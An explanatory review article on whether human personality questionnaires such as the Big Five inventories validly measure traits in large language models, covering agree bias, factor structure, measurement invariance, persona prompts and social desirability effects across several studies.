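# The validity of human personality tests for language models

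## How a personality questionnaire measures a trait

On a personality questionnaire, people rate how well short statements, such as "I am talkative", describe them. Psychologists combine the ratings into a score, which they interpret as the strength of a trait, a lasting tendency to think, feel or behave in a certain way. Researchers have recently given the same questionnaires to large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. They describe one model as highly agreeable, for example, and another as somewhat neurotic. Researchers dispute whether such scores measure anything in a model, a question Dorner, Sühr, Samadi and Kelava raise in the title of their 2023 paper, *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* The answer depends on how questionnaires work for people and on what must be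 true before one can be used with a new kind of respondent.

Most of this research uses the Big Five, the standard set of five traits for describing human personality. The traits are openness (curiosity, imagination and a liking for novelty), conscientiousness (being organized and hard-working), extraversion (being outgoing and assertive), agreeableness (being kind and cooperative) and neuroticism (being prone to worry and distress). Psychologists derived these traits from the English words for describing people, not from a theory of the mind. They assumed that the vocabulary contains all the descriptions that matter, and looked for groups of descriptions that tend to go together. As Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues noted in *How Universal Is the Big Five?* (2013), no worked-out theory predicts from first principles that there should be five.

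### Items, keys and scores

Each statement on a questionnaire is called an item, and respondents usually rate it from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Questionnaires for the Big Five differ mostly in length. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 items, its successor the BFI-2 has 60, and the IPIP-NEO, a public-domain inventory, has 300.

Items also differ in direction. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) gives two examples from the neuroticism scale. "I worry about things" is forward-keyed because agreement indicates more neuroticism, while "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed because agreement indicates less. The scorer subtracts each reverse-keyed answer from 6, so that a 5 becomes a 1 and a 2 becomes a 4, and then averages all the items on the scale to get the trait score.

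Questionnaires include reverse-keyed items because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Psychologists call this acquiescence, and the literature on language models often calls it agree bias. A respondent who answers 4 to each of ten forward-keyed extraversion items scores 4 and looks fairly extraverted. If five of the ten items are reverse-keyed, those five answers are scored as 2s and the average drops to 3, the midpoint of the response scale. Real inventories are seldom perfectly balanced. The IPIP-NEO measures neuroticism with 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, so a respondent who answered 4 to all of them would score 3.1.

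Balancing the items therefore keeps the habit from inflating the score, but it does not make the score meaningful, because a person of average extraversion also scores 3. A researcher has to look at the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately to tell the two respondents apart.

### From answers to a latent trait

Nobody observes extraversion itself. It is a latent trait, a property that psychologists infer from the pattern of answers, and the inference needs a model of how the trait produces the answers. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, a later version of the paper by Dorner and colleagues, write the simplest such model as

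X = λW + ε

Here X is the list of answers, one number per item, and W is the latent trait, or the list of five traits in the case of the Big Five. The table λ holds the loadings, which express how strongly each item depends on each trait. Everything else that affects an answer goes into the error ε, including a misread word, a passing mood or some oddity of the item. Written out for a single item i and five traits, the model is

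xᵢ = λᵢ₁w₁ + λᵢ₂w₂ + λᵢ₃w₃ + λᵢ₄w₄ + λᵢ₅w₅ + εᵢ

If the researcher puts answers and traits on a standard scale, and the traits are uncorrelated, an item's loading on a trait is the correlation between the two. Suppose that "I am talkative" has a loading of 0.7 on extraversion and zero on the other four traits. Extraversion accounts for 0.7², or 49%, of the variation in answers to that item, and error accounts for the remaining 51%. A reverse-keyed item has a negative loading until the scorer reverses its scores.

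A test's factor structure is the pattern of which items vary together. The BFI-2 has 60 items and five traits, so it has 300 loadings, one for each item on each trait. If the test works as intended, each item loads strongly on its own trait and close to zero on the other four, which is called simple structure.

Researchers check this in two ways. In exploratory factor analysis, they specify only the number of factors and estimate all 300 loadings from the correlations among the answers. They then rotate the solution into the form that is easiest to interpret and see whether the twelve extraversion items load mainly on the same factor. Many studies use principal component analysis, a closely related method, for the same purpose. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers use their hypothesis to fix 240 of the loadings at zero, estimate the other 60, and test how well this model reproduces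 the observed correlations. Two common measures of fit are the comparative fit index (CFI), which by convention should be at least 0.95, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which should be no more than 0.06.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of a test's scores. Researchers often summarize it by Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of items k and the average correlation r̄ between pairs of items after the reverse-keyed ones have been turned around:

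α = k r̄ / [1 + (k − 1) r̄]

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.81, above the usual benchmark of 0.70. Sixty items with an average correlation of 0.1 give 0.87, so a long test can look reliable even though its items are only weakly correlated.

Nothing in the formula for alpha refers to the trait. If each respondent had a favorite number and gave it to every item, their answers to any two items on an all-forward scale would correlate perfectly, and alpha would reach its maximum of 1, although no one had paid attention to what the items were about. On a perfectly balanced scale, all of them would score exactly 3. Sühr and colleagues also warn that alpha assumes a single factor behind the items, with equal loadings. When a confirmatory factor analysis shows that this structure does not fit, alpha no longer measures reliability, however high it is.

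Reliability is necessary but not sufficient for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the trait it is meant to measure. Evidence for construct validity comes from how test scores correlate with other measures. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same trait, as when people who score high on extraversion in the IPIP-NEO also score high on it in the BFI. It has discriminant validity if it agrees much less with measures of different traits. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) require an average gap of at least 0.40 between these two kinds of correlation. An extraversion scale that correlates at 0.8 with another extraversion scale and at 0.3 with an agreeableness scale would pass.

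Criterion validity is the degree to which scores relate to outcomes that the trait should influence. In the United States and other rich countries, for example, conscientious people tend to perform better at work and earn more. If the criterion is a second questionnaire, a habit of agreeing with statements can affect both scores and produce a correlation by itself. A correlation with observed behavior or income is stronger evidence because this habit is less likely to explain it.

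### Carrying a test to another population

All of this evidence is specific to the population it came from. *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations* (Laajaj, Macours and colleagues, 2019) examined 14 low- and middle-income countries and found that conscientiousness did not significantly predict income in ten of them. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) Conscientiousness may matter less for income in those countries, or the questionnaire may not have measured conscientiousness there.

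The condition that would rule out the second explanation is measurement invariance. In symbols,

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

where F is the distribution of answers x, w is the level of the trait and v is the group to which a respondent belongs. Once the trait level is known, knowing the group adds nothing. Two people who are equally extraverted should be equally likely to answer 4 to "I am talkative", whether they live in Boston or San Francisco.

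Psychologists test the condition in increasingly strict steps, each of which requires the one before. They first check whether the same items belong to the same factors in both groups (configural invariance). If they do not, *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* states, scores cannot be compared across the groups at all. The next step requires equal loadings (metric invariance), which allow researchers to compare how traits correlate with each other in the two groups. To compare average scores, they also need equal intercepts (scalar invariance). An intercept is the answer expected from someone who is average on the trait, a term that the short formula above leaves out. If parties are part of ordinary social duty in one country, people there may rate "I like to go to parties" a point higher than equally extraverted people elsewhere, and they will look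 more extraverted than they are. The strictest step requires equal residual variances, meaning that the error is equally large in both groups.

Tests do fail in this way among people. Gurven and colleagues gave a translated BFI to 632 adults of the Tsimane, forager-farmers in lowland Bolivia who had on average 1.2 years of schooling. After a short tutorial and a comprehension test, an interviewer read out 43 items, and respondents answered on a cardboard scale with drawings. The researchers had dropped the item about "an active imagination" because they could not translate it. Alpha ranged from 0.31 for neuroticism to 0.69 for conscientiousness. In the confirmatory analysis, the CFI was far too low at 0.716, though the RMSEA was just acceptable at 0.059, which shows that one index is not enough to judge fit. Even after the researchers rotated the Tsimane loadings to match those of an American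 sample as closely as possible, the similarity averaged 0.62, against a benchmark of 0.90. Instead of the Big Five, they found what looked more like two broad factors, which they called prosociality and industriousness.

The scores carried some information, since Tsimane who scored high on extraversion struck the interviewer as less shy. But so did those who scored high on agreeableness, conscientiousness or openness, which is a sign of poor discriminant validity. Agree bias does not explain most of the failure. Correcting for it did not bring out the five factors, and asking 430 adults to rate their spouses gave worse results. Leaving out the reverse-keyed items raised the similarity to 0.76, still well short of the benchmark.

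The Tsimane may have a different personality structure, or the questionnaire may not have worked properly with them. Laajaj and colleagues give some reason to suspect the questionnaire. They pooled 29 face-to-face surveys of 94,751 people in 23 countries and found an average similarity to the American structure of only 0.73. The average was 0.90 among volunteers from some of the same countries who had answered the items on a website, so culture alone is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the volunteers were young and highly educated, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the interview from that of schooling. Sühr and colleagues leave open two similar explanations for language models, that a model may lack a human kind of personality or that the test may measure something else in it.

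### Giving the questionnaire to a model

To test a model, a researcher writes a prompt containing the instructions, one item and the answer options, and asks for a single number or letter. The simplest procedure puts each item in a fresh prompt, so that earlier answers cannot affect later ones. The researcher can also keep all items in one conversation, which is closer to how a person fills in a form. However, the model then predicts each answer from text that includes the earlier items and answers, so a chance answer early on may shift later ones in the same direction.

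The researcher must also decide what counts as the answer. One method is to use the number that the model writes. Some replies may contain no valid number. Sühr and colleagues scored these as 3, while Meyer and colleagues restricted the output of the openly available models to the permitted answers. Another method is to read the probabilities that the model assigns to "1" through "5" as the next token (the unit of text that it predicts). Because some probability goes to other tokens, the researcher divides each of these five probabilities by their sum. If "3", "4" and "5" have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, and "1" and "2" have none, the rescaled values are 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125. The most likely written answer is 4, but the probabilities also show how close the alternatives were. Meyer and colleagues read probabilities only from the openly available models and used written answers for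 the commercial ones.

Deciding who counts as the respondent is harder, because factor analysis relies on differences between respondents and a single model supplies very few. Sühr and colleagues raised the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in the output, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still showed no variation on most items.

One solution is to count each model as one respondent and compare many models. Meyer and colleagues did this with 56 models in their default state, without any assigned character, arguing that default behavior matters most for actual use. Fifty-six is a small sample for personality research, and their human comparison group had 20,993 members. They also counted different sizes of the same model family as separate respondents, so the 56 models are probably less independent of each other than 56 unrelated people would be.

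The other solution is to treat one model as a population. A persona prompt instructs the model to answer as a described person, for instance a vegan who practices yoga and works in marketing, and each new description creates a new respondent. Serapio-García and colleagues combined 50 short self-descriptions with varied wordings of the instructions and answer options to get 1,250 simulated profiles per model. That is plenty for the statistics, but the variation comes from the prompts. If a thousand actors filled in a questionnaire in character, we would learn mainly about the characters, and perhaps about the actors' skill. A good factor structure across personas would be evidence that a model simulates differences between people well, but it would not by itself justify calling the model extraverted when it answers without a persona.

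There are three views on how valid the scores are. Serapio-García and colleagues hold that the tests can validly measure the personality that some models simulate under suitable prompts. Meyer and colleagues conclude that the apparent profiles of models in their default state are largely artifacts of the tests. A third view, which Meyer and colleagues leave open, is that models may have stable dispositions, but finding them will require tests designed for models.

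## Do the tests measure the same thing in models as in people?

The argument for giving personality tests to language models starts from their training data, a huge amount of human writing that carries traces of its authors' personalities, values and prejudices. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, argue that models therefore acquire psychological traits, "metaphorically speaking", and that these traits may influence what the models write. Because questionnaires and models both work through language, a questionnaire should be able to reveal the traits.

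As a demonstration, Pellert and colleagues gave the BFI to several older models, using them as text classifiers and treating the probability that each answer followed from the item as the model's response. The six English profiles were similar, with high agreeableness and extraversion and low neuroticism. The models may have shared a well-adjusted personality, or the test may have hardly distinguished between them. Pellert and colleagues acknowledged that several of their assumptions were still untested.

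### Evidence that the scores are valid

Serapio-García and colleagues did much of that testing. They released their paper in 2023 and published the peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They had each of 18 models answer as 1,250 simulated profiles built from 50 self-descriptions. As each profile, the models completed the IPIP-NEO, the BFI and 11 scales covering emotion, aggression, values and creativity, so the researchers could correlate the profiles' scores across tests.

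The results depended heavily on how developers had trained the model. For Flan-PaLM 540B, a large Google model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, scores on the two Big Five inventories correlated at 0.90 on average. For the three base versions of Meta's Llama 2, which Meta had trained only to continue text, the average correlation was about zero. The chat versions, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions, reached 0.59 at the smallest size and about 0.8 at the two larger ones. Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o also passed the test of discriminant validity, with gaps of 0.51 and 0.48, above the required 0.40. In the larger instruction-tuned models, higher agreeableness scores generally went with less reported aggression, and higher openness scores with more reported creativity, as they do in people.

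These correlations are unlikely to be noise. The model answered each item in a separate prompt that did not include its other answers, yet its ratings of 300 statements agreed closely with its ratings of 44 different ones. Something in the prompt must have affected both sets of answers consistently.

Serapio-García and colleagues then tested whether models' questionnaire scores matched the personality expressed in their writing. They wrote prompts that set one of five traits to one of nine levels, using adjectives such as "talkative" with qualifiers such as "extremely". Combining these prompts with 50 self-descriptions gave 2,250 characters. The largest model tested from each of four families wrote social media posts as these characters, and separate software estimated personality from the posts. The estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38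 in earlier research on people.

However, the same prompt shaped both the answers and the posts. A model told that it is extremely talkative will agree that it talks a lot and write chatty posts, because it is following the same instruction in both tasks. The correlation could be high even if the model had no such tendency without the instruction. Researchers don't assign people their traits before a study, so the comparison with 0.38 unfairly favors the models.

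Evidence from *Applying psychometrics to large language model simulated populations* (Mercer, Martin and Swatton, 2026) suggests that when a model plays a character, its personality scores mainly describe the character rather than the model. GPT-4 played 310 characters with short biographies. As each character, it rated itself on 1,710 adjectives and then answered a questionnaire for the HEXACO, a six-trait alternative to the Big Five that adds honesty-humility. The two sets of scores had an average absolute correlation of 0.77. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from another company, answered the questionnaire as the same characters, its scores correlated with GPT-4's adjective ratings almost as strongly, at 0.75. The correlation for the much smaller Llama 3.2 was only 0.22, so models do differ in how well they can play a part.

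Another weakness is that all 11 related scales in the study by Serapio-García and colleagues were also questionnaires. The researchers added the posts because they recognized that a shared method could inflate the correlations. Models may also have learned the tests during training. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that training had exposed most of the models it examined to standard inventories, including the BFI. The study checked whether models had memorized the items, had learned the scoring rules and could aim for a given score. A model that has learned which items belong to extraversion can answer them consistently without any tendency to be outgoing.

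Serapio-García and colleagues did not rely on factor analysis to check whether the items grouped as they do in people. They argued that they were not designing a new test and that scores with good validity did not need the check. They also argued that their profiles reused the same 50 descriptions and so did not vary randomly, as factor analysis requires. This lack of random variation weakens their results too, because the correlations between tests come from the same 1,250 profiles. In a cautious exploratory analysis, just over 72% of the IPIP-NEO items loaded on the expected factor for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, compared with less than 45% for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct.

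### Two experiments on agreement and structure

Dorner, Sühr, Samadi and Kelava focused on factor structure. They presented *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* at a workshop in 2023, expanded and retitled it in 2024, and published it in 2025 at EAAMO, a conference on equity and access in algorithms.

Their first experiment used the IPIP Big Five Markers, a 50-item test. Sühr and colleagues gave it to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 (the 70B chat version) without personas and compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken the test online. After reversing the scores of the reverse-keyed items in the usual way, they defined the agree bias of respondent i as

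aᵢ = (average score on forward-keyed items) − (average score on reverse-keyed items)

A respondent who rates both kinds of item consistently gets a value near 0. One who answers 5 to everything gets 5 − 1 = 4. The formula is easier to interpret in terms of the original answers. If F and R are the average answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items before any reversal, then

aᵢ = F − (6 − R) = F + R − 6

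so the agree bias is the amount by which the two averages together exceed two midpoints of 3.

People's average agree bias was close to zero. GPT-4 had a bias of 0.6, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had about 1.5, which is what a respondent would get by averaging 3.75 on both kinds of item. Fewer than one in 200 people had a bias that large. GPT-4's bias was higher than that of 89% of people, which is high but not statistically unusual, so this experiment is much stronger evidence against the tests' validity for the other two models. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from training models on people's ratings of their answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback), since raters may prefer answers that agree with them.

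In the second experiment, the same models answered the 60-item BFI-2 as 100 different personas, each made up of a few statements about a person's life. The researchers gave the test once with each item in a separate prompt and once with all the items in one conversation. In a third version, they left out the personas and fixed the first answer at one of the five options so that the later answers would vary.

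None of the models, in any version, showed the simple structure that the BFI-2 has in people. GPT-4 separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items to a limited extent, and the other two models even less. The confirmatory analysis gave the following results for personas in a single conversation. The first three columns of figures are averages over the five traits.

| Respondents | Alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three facets per trait | CFI, all five traits together |
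|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The facets are narrower traits within each of the Big Five. For extraversion, they are sociability, assertiveness and energy level. The last human figure comes from the IPIP Big Five Markers rather than the BFI-2, so the figures in that column are not directly comparable.

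Llama 2 has the highest alpha in the table and the worst fit for a single trait. This can happen because alpha depends on how strongly the items correlate on average, while the CFI depends on whether the correlations have the pattern that one trait would produce. Suppose the twelve items of a scale form two clusters of six, with correlations of 0.9 within each cluster and 0.3 between them. The average correlation is 0.57, which gives an alpha of 0.94, although the scale measures two different things. Llama 2's answers may not have had exactly this pattern, but its CFI of 0.49 means that a single factor removed only about half of the misfit of a model in which the items are uncorrelated.

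For this reason, Sühr and colleagues do not treat these alphas as evidence of reliability. They also reject McDonald's omega, a related index that reached 0.96 for Llama 2 but assumes a factor model that fits the data.

### How strong the inference is

Sühr and colleagues conclude that the BFI-2 is not measurement invariant between people and language models, but they did not run the formal test, a multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. This test constrains the loadings to be equal in both groups and checks whether the fit gets worse, which makes sense only if the factor model already fits each group separately. The factor model did not fit the language models' responses, and failure at this basic step rules out the stricter kinds of invariance, so the researchers had good reason to stop.

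The conclusion then depends on how well the factor model fits each group, and some of the human figures were also weak. With one factor per trait, the CFI was 0.79 for people and 0.78 for GPT-4, both far below the conventional 0.95, so GPT-4 arguably fails the test in the same way as people do. More realistic factor models give better evidence of a difference. Adding the three facets raised the human CFI to 0.90 and lowered GPT-4's to 0.55. When a factor for agree bias was added as well, the fit for the human samples was acceptable or very close to it, but the software could not find a solution for the language models.

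However, samples of one hundred questionnaires are small for a 60-item test, and a small sample alone can make loadings unstable or prevent the software from finding a solution. The personas are another possible cause. Someone's diet, job and hobbies reveal little about whether they worry or keep their promises, so the answers may not have varied in five independent ways.

Mercer and colleagues found that the choice of personas matters. The personas' biographies included facts about personality, and their occupations matched census data. GPT-4's self-ratings on the adjectives had a coherent structure, but the most reliable solution had ten factors instead of six, with emotionality split across three of them. A second, less varied set of personas gave eight factors and none for honesty, probably because GPT-4 had given those personas only mild faults, such as poor time management. Better personas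 may therefore produce a clearer structure, but the structure differed from the human one and changed with the personas.

Sühr and colleagues offer two explanations for why their results look worse than those of Serapio-García and colleagues. The first is that the IPIP-NEO may suit language models better than the BFI-2, or be more reliable because it is longer. The second is that Google's PaLM models may be better at simulating the range of human personalities.

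Test length could explain much of the difference in alpha. GPT-3.5's alpha of 0.72 on twelve items corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.18 between items. The IPIP-NEO has sixty items per trait, which would give an alpha of 0.93 at the same average correlation, and Serapio-García and colleagues found excellent reliability for GPT-3.5 on that test. But a longer test would not improve the factor structure.

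The two groups also disagree less about particular models than their conclusions suggest. In the study by Serapio-García and colleagues, the gap between convergent and discriminant correlations was only 0.28 for GPT-3.5 and 0.39 for Llama 2-Chat 70B, both below the 0.40 that the researchers required. Sühr and colleagues tested versions of the same two models. Serapio-García also co-wrote a later study with a negative result, *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow, 2024). The researchers gave the BFI to OpenAI models with two styles of persona prompt and expected to recover the Big Five, but the confirmatory analysis failed, most likely because the supposed traits correlated too highly with each other.

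### Tests without personas

In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) used no personas, which avoided the problem of choosing them. They collected 401 responses from each of three GPT models, varying only the temperature, and compared them with the answers of 365 people in the United Kingdom. The questionnaires were the HEXACO-60 and a scale of "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty.

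GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. On the HEXACO-60, the confirmatory analysis produced impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 and no solution for GPT-4. The fit for human answers was also mediocre, with a CFI of 0.75, but an exploratory analysis of those answers recovered most of the expected groups of items. In both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits. Runs apparently differed most in how the model responded to whether an item was reverse-keyed, rather than in the level of any trait.

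Total scores alone would have hidden this. In people, honesty-humility correlated negatively with all four dark traits, with correlations between −0.33 and −0.57. The correlations for GPT-4 were also negative, at about −0.2, which a researcher could have taken as support for validity. For GPT-3.5 they were about +0.4, meaning that higher honesty-humility scores tended to go with higher scores on the dark traits.

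This design has its own weakness. If one person filled in a questionnaire 401 times, the small differences between attempts would not reveal the structure of human personality either. Peereboom and colleagues concede that their analysis works only if a model resembles a population, and that researchers cannot validate a test on a single individual.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, avoid both problems by counting each model as one respondent. They first checked whether the items in five Big Five inventories described language models appropriately. The original items did not, but items adapted for models could. They then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families. Four of the five traits were nearly indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92, so any two of them shared at least about 85% of their variance. Differences between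 models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores, so knowing which model had answered would hardly help predict a score.

Training may explain why the traits merged. Zierahn and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher on socially desirable traits than their base versions. If tuning moves several traits in the desirable direction at once, a sample of models with different amounts of tuning will show one broad dimension where people show several. The respondents are not fully independent of each other, as in the study of 56 models by Meyer and colleagues, but neither odd personas nor random sampling can explain this result. Studies have now failed to find the human structure when the variation came from personas, from repeated runs and from differences between models. A Big Five score is therefore unlikely to mean the same thing in a model as in a person.

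The most favorable recent results come from a different kind of test. In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) adapted the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI-2), whose 567 true-or-false statements assess both personality and mental disorders. They added sentences to 100 character descriptions to lower a trait such as depression, raise it slightly or raise it strongly. In large instruction-tuned models from the Qwen-2 and Llama-3 families, scores moved in the expected direction in 98% to 100% of cases when the sentences were meant to raise the trait strongly, and in 95% to 97% when they were meant to lower it. Alpha was mostly around 0.8, as it is in people. Vasiliuk and colleagues conclude that the test is valid for language models.

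The shifts show that these models can work out how a described person would answer. Neither the shifts nor a good alpha shows that the items have the same structure in models as in people. Average scores also differed so much between people and models that Vasiliuk and colleagues had to standardize the scores on a group of 41 models. A score of 50 therefore means average for those models and is not comparable to a patient's score of 50.

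The scores did carry some information about the models. For example, models with higher scores on the Defensiveness scale tended to give longer answers to two sets of reasoning questions, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.81. But psychologists don't mean long answers by defensiveness, and a scale can distinguish between models without measuring the trait it is named after.

The MMPI-2 includes scales for detecting careless or indiscriminate answers. Based on these scales, Vasiliuk and colleagues excluded Falcon-7B Instruct, which had answered "true" to 96% of the statements. The Big Five inventories have no such scales, so researchers who use them have to look for response habits themselves.

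## How response bias and prompt wording shape the scores

Meyer and colleagues looked for such habits in 56 models, 46 openly available and 10 proprietary. They used 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures a single trait. Five were the Big Five scales of the IPIP-NEO. The other 24 came from a set of risk-taking questionnaires and behavioral tasks that 1,507 people had completed in a laboratory.

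### Separating trait from bias

Their measurement model treats an answer x as the sum of a trait, a habit and noise:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b is a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale whatever the item says, and ε is noise. The trait pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions because k changes sign, while the bias pushes them in the same direction. If F and R are the average answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items before any reversal, then apart from noise

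F = θ + b and R = 2m − θ + b

and solving for the two unknowns gives

θ = m + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on forward-keyed extraversion items (F) and 3.8 on reverse-keyed ones (R), on a scale with a midpoint of 3. Its estimated trait is 3.2 and its bias (b) is 1.0, so it is close to neutral on extraversion but agrees with most statements. A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would report a score of 4.2, while one who used only the reverse-keyed items would report 6 − 3.8 = 2.2, which would make the same model look withdrawn. The agree bias that Sühr and colleagues measured, F + R − 6, is twice b on this scale. Their value of 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 corresponds to a b of 0.75, and their value of 0.6 for GPT-4 corresponds to a b of 0.3.

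The model also predicts that F and R will be negatively correlated across respondents if they differ mainly in the trait, and positively correlated if they differ mainly in bias. Among 20,993 people, Meyer and colleagues found correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits. Among the 56 language models, the correlations ranged from +0.61 for agreeableness to +0.81 for extraversion. Without the five models that gave every item the same number, they were still between +0.55 and +0.74.

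Meyer and colleagues also express this result as a share of variance. Bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the systematic variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. The share is calculated as (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between F and R, so these percentages are not separate evidence. A correlation of 0.61, for example, gives 81%.

Larger models were only slightly less biased. Among the open models, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the correlations between the size of the bias and the logarithm of model size were only −0.14 to −0.25, and none was statistically significant. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Across the instruments with both kinds of item, their average bias on a common index was 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average person. The figure for people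 understates how biased individuals are, because one person's lean toward agreement cancels another's lean toward disagreement. Compared with the median individual, the proprietary models had about the same bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness and about twice as much on openness and extraversion.

### Why biased answers look reliable

The measurement model also shows how much of a test's reliability can come from response bias. After the scorer reverses the scores on reverse-keyed items, the covariance of two items is the trait variance plus the bias variance if they have the same keying, and the trait variance minus the bias variance if they have opposite keying. Suppose the trait accounts for 10% of each item's variance, bias for 50% and noise for 40%. Any two forward-keyed items then correlate at 0.6, and a test of ten such items has an alpha of 0.94. If five of the ten items are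 reverse-keyed and the respondents stay the same, 25 of the 45 pairs have opposite keying and correlate at −0.4. The average correlation falls to 0.04 and alpha to 0.32.

Meyer and colleagues define a test's response orthogonality as the proportion of items on which trait and bias push answers in opposite directions. Their 29 instruments ranged from entirely forward-keyed (0) to balanced (0.5). Response orthogonality's correlation with the average correlation between items was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' average correlation between items was 0.61, and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero and some alphas were negative.

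The pattern held in all ten combinations of prompt and scoring method that the researchers tried, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95. Trouble with words such as "not" does not explain it either, because the correlations between F and R hardly changed when the researchers used only reverse-keyed items without negation.

Behavioral tasks had the same problem. A respondent who likes risk should pick the riskier of two lotteries whether it is labeled A or B. A model biased toward the label "B" will pick B either way, so it looks like a consistent risk-taker if B is always the risky option. In one task, however, the risky option was in one position for gains and the other for losses. A respondent who takes risks only to avoid losses could look biased there, so that task is weaker evidence than the balanced questionnaires.

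### Differences between models and levels of a trait

Models can all have a trait even if it explains little of the variation in their scores, because an analysis of differences cannot detect a trait that all respondents share to the same degree. Suppose that every model has a true agreeableness between 4.2 and 4.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that bias has a standard deviation of 0.3. Bias then accounts for 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01), or 90%, of the variation in their scores, even though all the models are agreeable.

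Some commercial models have similar profiles. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had average agreeableness scores of 4.24, 4.27 and 4.27 on the BFI, compared with 3.66 for people. Their neuroticism scores were between 1.96 and 2.11, about one point below the human average of 3.04. Agree bias cannot produce this combination. Both BFI scales contain more forward-keyed than reverse-keyed items, so a habit of agreeing or disagreeing would move both scores in the same direction, and the models must have responded to the content of the items.

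Most trait estimates for the 56 models were close to the midpoint, which gives less support to the idea that models share high trait levels. The results of Meyer and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence against ranking models by their scores than against the claim that particular assistants describe themselves as agreeable and calm. Such self-descriptions may have causes other than a trait.

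### Where the bias comes from

Sühr and colleagues had suggested that training on human feedback teaches models to agree. If this were the main cause of response bias, most models should lean toward agreement. Meyer and colleagues found that some models leaned toward agreement and others toward disagreement, and that each model's lean was fairly stable within the same kind of instrument. All three models in the 2023 experiment leaned toward agreement, but three models are too few to show how much dozens would vary. Feedback may still have increased agreement in those three.

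Older models provide a more direct test because some were not trained on human feedback. Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, gave about 1,000 items to five base models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. GPT-NeoX-20B answered "Very Accurate" 98.89% of the time, and OPT-30B answered "Moderately Inaccurate" 93% of the time. When the researchers left the statement blank, each model still preferred the same option. Strong biases in both directions can therefore arise without human feedback. Meyer and colleagues tested no such models, so it is still unclear how later training changes the bias.

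### Social desirability and claims of inner experience

Balanced keying does not protect a test against social desirability. A model that gives the flattering answer will agree that it is kind and disagree that it is rude. In the equations above, this raises the estimate of θ and leaves b unchanged, just as real agreeableness would.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, measured this effect by changing how many items of a 100-item Big Five questionnaire a model saw at once. They started a new session for each batch. GPT-4's scores moved in the desirable direction on every trait:

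| Trait | One item per prompt | Twenty items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

When given one item at a time, the procedure Meyer and colleagues mainly used, GPT-4 scored fairly close to the midpoint on most traits. Giving the models ten items at a time instead of one moved the scores by 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and only 0.18 for Llama 2.

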